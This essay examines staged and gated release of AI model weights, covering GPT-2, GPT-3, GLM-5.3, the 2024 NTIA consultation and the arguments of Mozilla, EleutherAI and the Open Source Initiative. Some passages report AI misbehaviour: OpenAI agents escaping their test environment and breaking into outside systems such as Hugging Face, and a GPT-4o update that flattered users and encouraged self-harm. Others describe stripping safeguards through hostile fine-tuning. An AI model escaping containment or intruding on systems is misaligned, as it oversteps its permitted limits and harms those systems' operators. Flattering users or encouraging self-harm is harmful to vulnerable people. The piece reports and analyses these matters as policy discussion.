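# Mozilla, EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative on gated release of AI models

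## What staged release is and why some developers want it

Staged release means publishing an AI model by widening access in steps, with time to look for harm before each one. Some AI companies and policy researchers advocate it. Many of them want the early steps to run through an interface the developer controls, with downloadable copies coming later, if at all. This is one kind of gated release, in which a developer or a government decides who may use a model and how. Critics of gated release object that whoever controls access also decides who may study the technology, build on it and compete with its owner.

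Three organisations have made that objection in different forms. Mozilla, the non-profit foundation and its companies behind the Firefox web browser, worries mainly that a few large firms will control the AI market. EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online group of volunteers who wanted an open counterpart to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI developed and kept on its own servers. It is now a non-profit research institute and cares most about whether outside scientists can examine the models. The Open Source Initiative maintains the definition that most of the software industry uses to judge whether a licence is open source. In 2024 it published a similar definition for AI, based on the principle that nobody should need permission to use, study, change or share a system.

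Mozilla, EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative all addressed the US government in 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, held a public consultation on AI models that anyone can download.

### Weights, interfaces and the steps between them

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training on many examples sets the weights, which determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and change the model without the developer. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes the usual alternative to releasing the weights as access through a website or an application programming interface (API). Through an API, a user's software sends inputs to the developer's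 servers and receives outputs, but the developer keeps the weights.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change its behaviour, at a small fraction of the original cost. The NTIA cites adapting a model to a language missing from its original training data as an example of a good use. Fine-tuning can also make a model stop refusing dangerous requests.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open. The steps below cover a similar range, arranged by what someone outside the company can do at each.

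| Step | What an outsider can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| No outside access | Read what the developer publishes about the model | Everything |
| Website or chat window | Type prompts and read answers | Filter, log, alter or withdraw the model; block accounts |
| API | Build the model into other software and query it in bulk | All of that, and also limit volume and vet applications |
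| API with fine-tuning | Train a customised version that stays on the developer's servers | Inspect the training data; delete the version |
| Weights for approved users | Examine the model's internals and modify it | Choose the recipients and bind them by contract |
| Weights for anyone | Run, modify and pass on copies, offline if they like | Publish a newer version and hope people adopt it |

A developer can go beyond releasing the weights and publish the training code and data, which the Open Source Initiative's definition takes into account.

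The last row of the table overstates what most people can do in practice. Running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight top-end Nvidia chips, which cost $200,000 or more upfront, not counting servers, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), a paper with a co-author from EleutherAI. Smaller models run on a personal computer. A person who hosts a model locally has a version that stays the same, which no API guarantees, because a company can change the model behind its interface without notice.

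### GPT-2 and GPT-3

The term "staged release" became common because of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was withholding the full model, which had 1.5 billion weights, because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. OpenAI published a much smaller version instead and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but it did not yet promise to release the rest. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI recast the decision as a staged release only in May, with progressively larger versions leading up to the full one.

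OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a version with 124 million weights in February, followed by 355 million in May and 774 million in August. The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) dates the release of the full model to 5 November. Between stages, OpenAI shared the larger versions with research partners. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the generated text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the previous version. OpenAI cited that small gap as a reason to release the full model, and added that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

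This supports staging less strongly than it may appear to. OpenAI released each stage of GPT-2 as a download rather than through an API, so it could not directly see how people used the model, and it conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. OpenAI was also not the only developer able to release a large text generator. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had released larger models. The stages did give researchers several months to study the larger versions before everyone had them, but it is hard to say whether they prevented any harm.

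OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-3, offering it through an API from June 2020, at first to a limited group of testers. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. First, selling access would pay for research. Second, the models were so large that few outside big companies could run them. Third, an API made it easier to respond to misuse, because OpenAI could approve customers, review applications before they went live and cut off those that caused harm. The company wrote that it seemed safer to "broaden access over time". More people were later able to use the API, but OpenAI never released the weights.

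GPT-2 had a temporary gate and GPT-3 a permanent one, but for the first few months an outsider would have struggled to tell which was which. The phrase about broadening access fits both. From the summer of 2019, at least, GPT-2 had a stated next step and some idea of what would stop it. OpenAI said that it planned to publish the largest version within months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind. It set no such terms for GPT-3. The reasons also differ in kind, since good test results can end a worry about safety but a need for revenue persists.

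In API-first staging, a developer offers a model through an API before releasing any weights, then releases them later. Neither case followed this order. Stability AI tried something close to it in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, which it hosted itself before publishing the weights. According to Solaiman's 2023 paper, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

The Chinese laboratory Z.ai made a more orderly attempt with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026. It held back the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning such flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 for the model's predecessor. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues,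 2026), which Z.ai employees co-wrote, says that vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access and the API followed, and the weights came last. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates the release of the weights to 28 August. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the ongoing one at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

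### The case for waiting

The argument for staged release is that a developer can offer a model through an API first and publish the weights later, but can't withdraw the weights once they are out. Even if hosting sites take the files down, people who already have copies can share them. If a developer is unsure whether a model will do serious harm, waiting keeps both options open, which is useful even if the model turns out to be fine.

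*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the point with two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. Later that year, it released gpt-oss-120b as a download. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have published a correction, but it would have had no reliable way to stop people using the copies they already had.

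Safeguards also hold up poorly once a model's weights are released. Many of the protections around a commercial model are separate programs that screen inputs and outputs, and a person running the model at home can leave them off. Refusal training is not much harder to remove. According to Casper and colleagues, the best resistance that independent testers have confirmed is several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Even a model that withstood thousands of steps might lose its protections in minutes, for tens of dollars. Removing dangerous material from the training data works better, and Tse and colleagues rank it among the most durable defences, but a model with no knowledge of a dangerous subject can still use a textbook that the user supplies.

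Another argument for staged release is that it lets developers monitor use. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned with the loss of human control over advanced AI, told the NTIA that a company running an API can watch the queries, the answers and any fine-tuning, but that nobody can do so when users host the model themselves (MIRI, 2024). OpenAI (2024) gave an example in its own comment. Working with Microsoft, it had detected and cut off state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which it could not have done if they had been running copies on their own machines. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its example does not show what share of abusers it caught. Users also get round the safeguards of closed models with cleverly worded prompts, although imperfect control is still better than none.

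Together, these points make a reasonable case for a pause. Casper and colleagues recommend staged deployment because a developer can watch for unexpected uses and revise its safeguards, or its plans, while revising them still makes a difference. OpenAI adds in its comment that a pause gives other people time to prepare, and compares a temporary limit to responsible disclosure in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it quiet until defenders have fixed it. For a model like GLM-5.3 the comparison is almost literal, because defenders can use the same model to find and fix the flaws first. It is less convincing for harms that can't be patched.

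An API period may not teach a developer much about open weights, because an API does not allow the worst things people do with weights. Casper and colleagues' partial answer is that a developer can offer fine-tuning through the API and deliberately leave the training data unrestricted, to see what people attempt while it can still intervene. The developer can also attack its own model before release. To their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported doing so by hostile fine-tuning.

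MIRI drew a harsher conclusion from much the same facts. Rather than propose staging, it wanted developers to publish weights only when they could be confident of causing no significant harm. It thought testing could not yet provide that confidence for powerful models, because new prompting and fine-tuning methods keep drawing out abilities that earlier tests missed. If that is right, two weeks or six months without incident behind an API is weak evidence of what the weights will make possible in two years. To favour staging, one has to believe that supervised use is informative enough to justify a step that cannot be undone. People who doubt this will tend to want the weights withheld, at least for the most dangerous models. MIRI did accept that the models of 2024 probably posed no catastrophic risk, and that closing them off would be a considerable loss to outside researchers.

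### Marginal risk and the NTIA's questions

All of this concerns what a developer loses by releasing weights. Harm to everyone else is a separate matter, usually measured by marginal risk, which is the risk an open-weight model adds beyond that of closed models and existing technology.

Suppose a political operative wants to flood a social network with false news stories. Fake accounts, automated posting and paid teams of trolls were all in use before GPT-2, as OpenAI acknowledged when it announced that model. A closed model adds fluent text in any quantity, but its developer may notice the pattern and close the operative's account, and can build a hidden label into the output so that platforms can recognise it. An equally capable open-weight model can write the same stories, but there is no account to close and the operative can strip out the label. The marginal risk of releasing the weights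 comes only from losing these safeguards, not from how persuasive the stories are, since the closed model's stories would be just as persuasive. That risk may be slight if the hard part of the operation is getting fake accounts past the platform, but it is larger if closed developers reliably catch such customers.

Much of the evidence on disinformation does not measure marginal risk. In another of the Cornell studies of GPT-2, 72% of one group of readers found synthetic articles credible, against 83% for real ones from the *New York Times*. That is good evidence that machine-written text can deceive, but the study compared it with honest journalism rather than with what a propagandist would otherwise have used. A joint comment to the NTIA, published by Stanford HAI (2024), reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse and found no persuasive evidence of marginal risk in six of them, including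 disinformation. The exception was child sexual abuse imagery. A lack of persuasive evidence does not show that the models were safe, and the comment covered only the models of early 2024.

The NTIA adopted marginal risk as its own framework and made it stricter by adding a comparison with weights already in circulation, reasoning that restrictions do the most good before a model is released. It also warned against using the idea to justify publishing an unsafe system because another already exists. Tse and colleagues add that a series of releases can create a large risk even if each one adds an acceptably small amount.

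The consultation came out of an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to gather views on the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights, and on how to regulate them. The NTIA published its request in February 2024 and received 332 comments. Some of its questions directly concerned staged release, such as whether access through a website, an API or a user's own machine carries more or less risk, and whether anyone can regain control of weights that have already spread. The agency also asked how to weigh security against innovation and competition. In its July 2024 report, it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

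Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, and Stefano Maffulli, who then led the Open Source Initiative, signed the joint comment in a personal capacity. Mozilla likewise urged in its own submission that debates about safety and open source AI "should center marginal risk".

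## Mozilla: the 2023 joint statement and the argument about competition

Mozilla was arguing against closely held AI models before the NTIA opened its consultation. Its best-known text on the subject is the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, a one-page open letter from October 2023. Mark Surman and Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla drafted it with Camille François of Columbia University, according to *Openness as Antidote* (2026), an article from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics. They released it on the eve of the UK AI Safety Summit, where world leaders met to discuss the dangers of advanced AI.

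Discussions around the summit included licensing large language models, which would require developers to get a government's permission. Surman and another signatory objected to the idea in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), published the following week. They quoted Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had written that licensing would "increase concentration and may worsen AI risks".

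### What the signatories agreed on

The joint statement has three aims. The signatories wanted independent researchers to find out sooner what AI models can do and what harm they cause. They wanted more public scrutiny, with regulators equipped to monitor large systems. They also wanted lower barriers for new companies that set out to build AI responsibly. Only the last aim is directly about competition, but the signatories also warned that governments in a hurry tend to choose rules that concentrate power.

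The signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but replied that people abuse proprietary technology too, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer "time and time again". The statement gives no examples. Open source software is the obvious one, but it fits only in part. Users install Mozilla's fix for a security hole in Firefox because they want to be safe. But if an open-weight model turns out to give useful help with a crime, people who want that help will want to keep the copy they have, even if the developer releases a safer version.

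The statement had 1,821 signatories, including Surman, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative. Some signatories, such as Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral, worked for companies whose business depends on being free to publish weights. Others had no such stake, including the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa and the security expert Bruce Schneier.

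In the statement's strongest sentence, the signatories called the idea that "tight and proprietary control" is the only protection against harm to society as a whole "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Someone can agree with that and still favour staged release. A developer who holds back weights for two months of testing, and has named a date for publishing them, does not think permanent control is the only safe path. The statement does not mention staging, so anyone who cites it as a rejection of API-first staging is adding a claim it does not make. The signatories also admitted that they disagreed about how open source AI should be "managed and released".

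The statement does give reasons to care how long a delay lasts. While a developer withholds the weights, outside researchers can examine less and new companies have less to build on, so by the signatories' own reasoning, each month of delay does harm. *A Third Way on AI* comes a little closer to discussing delay. In it, Surman and his co-author asked for "new approaches focused on responsible release" as an alternative to shutting open source AI down. They did not describe these approaches, but a short, well-defined delay would be an obvious candidate.

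### The argument in Washington

In March 2024 Mozilla and the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology organised a letter to the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, titled *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society*. Its signatories were 23 organisations, including EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative, and 24 academics. The signatories agreed that open models bring large benefits, that policy should rest on evidence of marginal risk, and that remedies should fit specific harms.

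The signatories opposed "heavy-handed" restriction of model weights, especially through export controls, though they did not claim that openness is always beneficial. They blamed earlier US export controls on encryption in early web browsers for holding back international online trade. In a footnote, they briefly argued that export controls on weights would bring in a licensing system, which could hurt small firms most. They therefore asked Raimondo to involve the agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science, as well as those for national security.

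These objections concern what a government might forbid, not a company's own choice to wait before publishing weights. The signatories also asked the administration to help develop better standards for "testing and releasing open models", which could easily include a period of staged access.

Mozilla went further when it wrote alone. Mozilla (2024) summarised its submission to the NTIA as arguing that openness spurs competition, advances science and makes AI easier to hold to account. It also said that companies citing misuse as a reason for staying closed had "a clear agenda to stifle competition and limit oversight" beneath their arguments. Mozilla offered little proof for this accusation about motive. Mixed motives are easier to show, since OpenAI itself listed revenue among its reasons for keeping GPT-3 behind an API. But a company can profit from gating a model and still be right about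 the danger, so the accusation does not settle whether gating is justified.

In its July 2024 report, the NTIA recommended that the government leave open weights unrestricted for the time being and watch for risks. Officials would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a risk crossed one. Restrictions remained an option and could include mandatory staged release, possibly with a government agency reviewing the model's licence at each stage. The NTIA also suggested measuring the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it, which is how long officials would have to act.

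Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI*, published that week, welcomed the outcome. It also made a significant concession, saying that the NTIA "rightly notes" that the evidence could not show that restrictions would never be appropriate. In 2024, Mozilla held that nobody had yet made the case for a government gate, but it left open the possibility that someone could.

### "Gradients of access"

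Also in July 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of the standards agency NIST, published draft guidance (NIST AI 800-1) on preventing the misuse of powerful models. It set seven objectives for developers. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Mozilla complained that the draft took a narrow view of who develops AI and how.

In its full comments, Mozilla said that the draft assumed a single developer who controls the model and offers it through an interface or an API. It called three of the seven objectives "fundamentally misaligned" with open source AI. One was to guard against theft of the model, which makes little sense if anyone may download it. Another was to manage misuse risk before deployment, but in a community project the weights may be public throughout development, and the person who deploys the model usually doesn't know the people who built it. The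 third of these was to gather information about misuse after deployment. Mozilla pointed out that developers cannot see what happens on other people's computers, and that trying to would probably invade users' privacy.

Those descriptions of how open projects work are accurate, and advocates of staged release give the same reasons, in almost the same words, for starting with an API. Mozilla concluded that the guidance should change to suit open models, whereas a supporter of staged release would conclude that the developer should look for problems before anyone can download the weights.

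Mozilla's most constructive proposal was that NIST define "gradients of access", a series of steps from no outside access, through chat windows and hosted APIs, to full download, and list the risks of each. The steps closely resemble Solaiman's levels of release. With such a list, officials could, for example, discuss the danger of letting customers fine-tune a model separately from the danger of letting them download it.

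This is compatible with staging but does not propose it. A gradient describes the choices available at any one time, while staging adds an order, a timetable and some test for moving on. A developer who wants to stage a release needs the information Mozilla asked for to judge the risk of the next step. Mozilla did not suggest that every model should start at the closed end, and its objection to the deployment rules suggests that it would oppose requiring this. A company such as Z.ai can run a model on its own servers for two weeks before publishing the weights, but volunteers who develop a model in public have no private period and may not be able to pay for an API. A government that required every developer to start with an API would in effect require them all to be the kind of company the NIST draft was written for.

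Mozilla has kept to this position. Its *A New Framework for Open Source AI* (2026) introduces an article in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, that treats openness as a gradient across data, code, weights and documentation. The framework deliberately avoids naming one correct level of openness for every system and leaves developers and regulators to decide case by case, so a temporary API period could be a reasonable choice. Mozilla is partly concerned with who makes the choice, and it lists "who gets a say" in setting the guardrails among the open questions.

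### Safety tools that travel with the model

Mozilla and Columbia University held a meeting in San Francisco on 19 November 2024 on how developers can prevent harm without having to rely on an API. It was the second in a series called the Columbia Convening, and more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists took part. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*. Their co-authors include staff of Mozilla, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral.

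François and colleagues argue that safety depends on the whole system at least as much as on the model inside it. In one of their examples, researchers found that speech-to-text software used by doctors to record consultations had inserted invented treatments and violent language into medical records. Whether these errors hurt anyone depends on how a clinic uses the software and whether somebody checks the records, and deciding who may download the model's weights doesn't affect either.

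They also described a practical disadvantage of open models. A business that uses a closed model through an API usually gets filters for harmful inputs and outputs with it, while one that runs an open-weight model has to find its own among tools that often duplicate one another and do not work together. The participants therefore proposed building shared, open safety tools that developers could attach to any model. They admitted to large gaps, including too few tests in languages other than English and weak defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the AI reads.

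Better tools would replace part of what an API provides. A hospital or school could have a safe system without depending on the company that trained the model, but a criminal would leave the filters off. François and colleagues distinguish deliberate harm from accidents and careless deployment, and their programme is much more convincing for accidents. The strongest case for staged release, as with GLM-5.3, concerns deliberate attackers.

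### How a gate turns into market power

Mozilla's history explains why it is so concerned about competition. In *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, published in early 2024, Surman, Bdeir and colleagues recalled that Microsoft was close to monopolising web browsers in the late 1990s, and that Mozilla built Firefox in response. They saw the same pattern in AI, where leading laboratories had "stopped publishing papers and started selling access to APIs", and large technology firms had invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, partly to win business for their cloud services.

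The argument starts with companies that depend on another company's model. A start-up that sells software for checking contracts, for example, might rely on a larger company's model through an API. The larger company can raise the price, change the model or launch its own contract checker. The NTIA noted that an established firm may even cut off a start-up that threatens it. If the weights were public, the start-up could move to another host or run the model itself, and having those options would improve its bargaining position even if it never used them. Government customers face the same problem. In comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, Mozilla (2024) recommended open source AI as a way to avoid being locked in to one supplier.

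The argument also covers the cost of following rules, which is harder for small developers to bear. If a law required a $1 million safety evaluation before each release, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford it, but a university laboratory might have to give up. The bureau had proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their plans every quarter, and Mozilla asked what this would mean for an American who contributes to a large open project in their spare time and has no control over it. Mozilla did not reject reporting as such, and even suggested that the bureau ask for the results of safety tests. It also proposed to NIST that smaller projects face lighter requirements, while acknowledging that this "may introduce additional risk".

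Finally, established companies have a commercial reason to ask for rules that keep free alternatives off the market. Surman and colleagues accused newer companies backed by the technology giants of asking for such rules. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with its own interests in AI start-ups, warned the NTIA about AI companies "seeking to insulate themselves from market competition", according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. Some supporters of regulation share the concern. The same digest includes The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted formal risk categories and thresholds for AI models but worried that excessive restrictions would concentrate the market.

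Mozilla's argument applies more strongly to compulsory staged release than to voluntary staged release. A developer that chooses to delay its own release imposes no compliance costs on its competitors and does not stop them publishing, but its customers can still become more dependent on it over time. Two weeks of API access to GLM-5.3 gave customers little chance to become dependent on Z.ai. After a year, a customer may have trained its staff, adapted its software and signed contracts around one company's service, and the eventual release of the weights would help it less. A developer could reduce this problem by announcing the date and conditions of the next stage at the outset. Compulsory staging would add compliance costs and lobbying to the problem of dependence.

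### Free weights and expensive chips

A serious objection to Mozilla's argument is that freely available weights leave most of the power with the same few companies. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that these companies still control the computing power, the data and the routes to customers, even when a model is open. On this view, those are bigger barriers to competition than restricted access to weights.

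The NTIA largely agreed about the most advanced models. Meta expected to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, while leading universities had hundreds. The NTIA thought open weights were unlikely to have much effect on competition at that level, and warned that they could make a market look more competitive than it is. A large company may also publish a model for strategic reasons, because if developers everywhere adopt it, the company sets the technical standard and benefits from their unpaid improvements. The NTIA expected more competition among businesses that build products on the models.

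Mozilla had already conceded most of this. In *A Third Way on AI*, Surman and his co-author wrote that open source "can be twisted to further consolidate power" and linked to an earlier paper by the same three critics. They put the price of a leading chip at up to $30,000 and noted that training a model like GPT-4 takes thousands of them. They wanted governments to pay for computing power for public research and start-ups. The Open Source Initiative's *OSI participates in Columbia Convening on openness and AI; first readouts available* reports that the first Columbia Convening, in February 2024, also recommended wider access to computing power and action against monopolistic practices.

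These concessions leave Mozilla with a narrower but sounder argument. Publishing weights sooner can let the contract-checking start-up change suppliers, and it lets several hosting companies compete to run the same model, though it will not produce a new competitor to OpenAI. A long API-only period puts those benefits at risk. But they have to outweigh any extra harm the weights make possible, and for a model with exceptional hacking ability they may not.

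### The test of July 2026

The question of dependence became a practical one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, left their test environment and broke into outside systems. These included Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing open models. Columbia IGP reports that Hugging Face could not determine the extent of the break-in or contain it with closed models from American laboratories, so it used a Chinese open-weight model to help.

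The incident supports the 2023 signatories in one respect, because the break-in came from a closed developer's own systems. Keeping the weights private does not protect the public from what a model does while its developer is running it. The choice of a Chinese model is harder to interpret. If the American models refused to analyse an attack, or their owners' account rules got in the way, Hugging Face was hindered by the kind of control that Mozilla criticises. If they were just worse at the job, the episode is weaker evidence about gated release. Either way, a single emergency does not show how most American firms choose their models.

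The availability of Chinese open-weight models complicates the claim that gated release concentrates power in the companies that control access. An American developer that restricts its model may lose users to a Chinese one that publishes weights, and this risk limits what the American developer can charge or forbid. That is good for competition, but it leaves American users relying on foreign companies' willingness to keep publishing. If an equally capable model is already available for download, the safety case for a gate that only American developers observe is also weaker.

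The US government was the other possible gatekeeper. On 24 July dozens of technology companies published an open letter urging the administration not to respond to the break-in with premature restrictions on open models, but with "targeted legal and commercial frameworks", much as Mozilla and its co-signatories had asked in March 2024. The letter is more reliable evidence of what industry wanted than of what would be safe, because many technology companies have a commercial interest in cheap, unrestricted models.

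A government gate would take some discretion away from the leading developers, since officials would decide when a model could move to the next stage. That would address part of Mozilla's complaint about private control. But it would not help small developers who cannot afford the review, and officials might come to rely on the few companies that understand the most advanced models. Mozilla raised this danger with the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2024, quoting a Vanderbilt University report on how such reliance gives one person or firm "considerable power over the government".

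## EleutherAI: releasing models so that outsiders can study them

EleutherAI worries about scientists who depend on a company's model, much as Mozilla worries about customers who do. Its founders came together in July 2020, a month after OpenAI opened the GPT-3 API. Most of them were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, according to *EleutherAI*, a short history of the group by Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022). They wanted the public to be able to use and study a model like GPT-3, and did not want its dangers to stay "hidden behind closed doors".

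In 2021 EleutherAI released GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion weights, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. GPT-NeoX-20B followed in February 2022, with 20 billion. Each was the largest English-language model of its type that anyone could download at the time. EleutherAI also published the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, and tools that many other groups now use to test language models.

The group did nearly all this work in public, on a chat server that anyone could join. Phang and colleagues admit that they could not check every conversation there for potentially harmful information. But they thought carefully about each major release, so EleutherAI had a point at which it could have withheld the weights. The community projects Mozilla described to NIST may have no such point.

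### What an API leaves out

Researchers can test how a model behaves through an API, but some questions also require knowing its training data. One is how often the model repeats its training text word for word, which matters for privacy and copyright. The usual test is to give the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and see whether it produces the rest. Researchers who don't know the training data can't choose the passages or tell a memorised sentence from a new one.

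Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, including researchers at Google, studied this using the GPT-Neo models, which EleutherAI had released as a volunteer group. In an early version of their paper, which EleutherAI quoted to the NTIA, they wrote that the research "would not have been possible" without those models and the Pile.

EleutherAI's Pythia, released in 2023, allows more detailed work. It is a set of 16 models, with between 70 million and 12 billion weights, all trained on text in a known order. For each model, EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Researchers can use them to find out roughly when a model learned a fact, then look up the text it had been trained on by that point. They can also restart training from a checkpoint with different data. EleutherAI's researchers did this, replacing masculine pronouns with feminine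 ones late in training to see how the change affected gender bias.

An API user normally sees only the finished model. Pythia's weakness is its size. Its largest model has less than a tenth as many weights as GPT-3, so what researchers learn from Pythia may not hold for the most capable systems.

### The case for releasing a copy of GPT-3

EleutherAI explained its policy in *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, a 2021 blog post written while it was still working towards a model of GPT-3's size. Its first reason was safety research. The group thought the first AI to transform society might be a much larger version of existing language models, with no new scientific idea. In that case, researchers should study these models before they became dangerous. They would need the weights to work out what happens inside a model, and small academic models would not be enough because some abilities appear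 only in large ones.

EleutherAI also argued that publishing would be safe because GPT-3 already existed and no malicious AI had taken over, so models of that size were not "world-endingly dangerous". This reasoning is similar to that behind API-first staging. OpenAI had run GPT-3 on its own servers for about a year without catastrophe, and EleutherAI took that as a reason to give everyone the weights of a similar model. MIRI's doubts about early testing apply to this inference too.

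EleutherAI did set a limit, saying it would not release a model of unprecedented size, with perhaps a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what such a system might do. That is more than 5,000 times the size of GPT-3, so the limit made no practical difference in 2021. But smaller models can also have unfamiliar abilities, so the same reasoning could apply to them. Applied strictly, it would have EleutherAI follow the leading developers and publish only what someone else had already tried out. The post does not explain how anyone would establish that an unprecedented model was safe enough to publish later, which is the problem staged release is meant to solve.

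EleutherAI's second reason was that secrecy would not keep language models from the people most likely to do damage with them. It guessed that OpenAI had done over 99% of the damage by publishing the GPT-3 paper, which showed that a fairly simple method worked with enough money. It also guessed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause over 99% of the harm, and assumed that they could pay to train their own models.

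The argument works well for a foreign intelligence service, but less well for a person with a grudge and a small budget, who cannot train a large model but can cheaply remove the safeguards from a published one. EleutherAI's guess about who causes the harm is plausible for propaganda, because governments have money and networks of fake accounts, but much less so for child sexual abuse imagery, which individuals have already made with open image generators.

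Unlike Mozilla's joint statement, the post directly addresses delaying the release of language models. EleutherAI wrote that delay "is not a solution" to attacks on public debate, since troll farms and social media algorithms would continue regardless. It compared language models to Photoshop, noting that society did not ban the software in response to faked photographs. It added that putting a model behind a commercial API costs a large company "little to nothing" and lets the company claim a contribution to safety.

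Mozilla made a similar accusation about motive, and neither accusation shows that the safeguard fails. The argument about delay is specific to disinformation and does not apply to software flaws, which defenders can fix during the delay, as with GLM-5.3.

### Who decides what researchers may study

By 2023 EleutherAI was putting more emphasis on companies' control over research. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a written statement to a US Senate forum that year, Biderman gave the example of Minerva, a language model for mathematics that Google developed in June 2022 and did not let mathematicians use. Google and several academics then built Baldur, a system to help with formal proofs, on top of Minerva. When the project ended, the academics lost access to the system they had helped create.

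EleutherAI responded by reproducing Minerva. Biderman recalled that a dozen academics thanked her at a workshop while this was under way. After EleutherAI released its first mathematics models, people at more than a dozen universities got in touch.

Minerva shows that a company can shut researchers out completely, but it is weak evidence against API-first staging, because Google did not offer mathematicians an API either. Mathematicians who only wanted help with their work would have been content with an API, and they can now pay for access to far stronger closed models. Baldur is more relevant because its academic authors had access on Google's terms, and only for the length of the project.

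A company with a public API has similar power. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice before retiring Codex, a model for writing computer code. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* that about a hundred academic papers had relied on it. To check one of those papers, another scientist has to give the same prompts to the same model. If a newer model gave a different answer, the cause could be either the change of model or a mistake in the original work.

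After complaints, OpenAI said that researchers could keep using Codex through a special access programme. That dealt with the immediate problem, but OpenAI still decided who could repeat the experiments. If the weights had been public, withdrawing Codex from the API would only have inconvenienced researchers.

Biderman also told the senators that companies "regularly suspend accounts" of researchers who test the limits of their models. The only source she linked at that point is a Reuters report on Google's oversight of its own researchers, which does not show how often companies suspend outsiders. The claim is still plausible, because probing a model for dangerous behaviour can look exactly like trying to misuse it.

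Biderman argued more broadly that closed models are unsafe and that a commercial API merely hides the danger. She thought the safety filters on popular models did more to make them look safe than to make them safe. She linked to a *New Scientist* article about DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator that added words such as "black" or "female" to some users' prompts. This can produce more varied pictures without making the model any less biased, and someone who sees only the pictures will struggle to tell whether the model has improved. If safeguards are as flimsy as Biderman argued, however, publishing the weights makes them even easier to remove.

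Releasing weights would not have satisfied her either. She complained that even companies that publish their models were becoming secretive about how they trained them, and she blamed uncertainty over copyright. A company that discloses its training data risks a lawsuit. She most wanted senators to remember the need for clearer copyright law. A developer that completes a staged release, weights included, but keeps its training data secret can still leave outsiders unable to study memorisation properly.

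EleutherAI's 2024 comment to the NTIA extended the argument to people who deploy models. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, EleutherAI thought restricting open weights would have serious drawbacks and comparatively little benefit. A hospital, for instance, knows more about its patients and staff than a distant developer does. Having the weights lets it set its own restrictions, study the model's internal behaviour and keep medical records on its own computers. If it also has the training data, it can look for signs that the model is unsuitable for the job. The summary does not mention a temporary API stage, and a hospital could wait a few weeks for most of these benefits.

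Supporters of gated release reasonably reply that researchers can have deeper access without everyone having it. A developer can give approved scientists the weights under contract, or let them run experiments on the model's internals on the developer's servers. The research organisation RAND told the NTIA that controlled access could provide many of the benefits of public weights with less risk. Anthony Barrett, another commenter, agreed that independent testing does not require public weights. He also recommended releasing models through an API first and withholding the weights until a long enough period of controlled access had passed without substantial harm.

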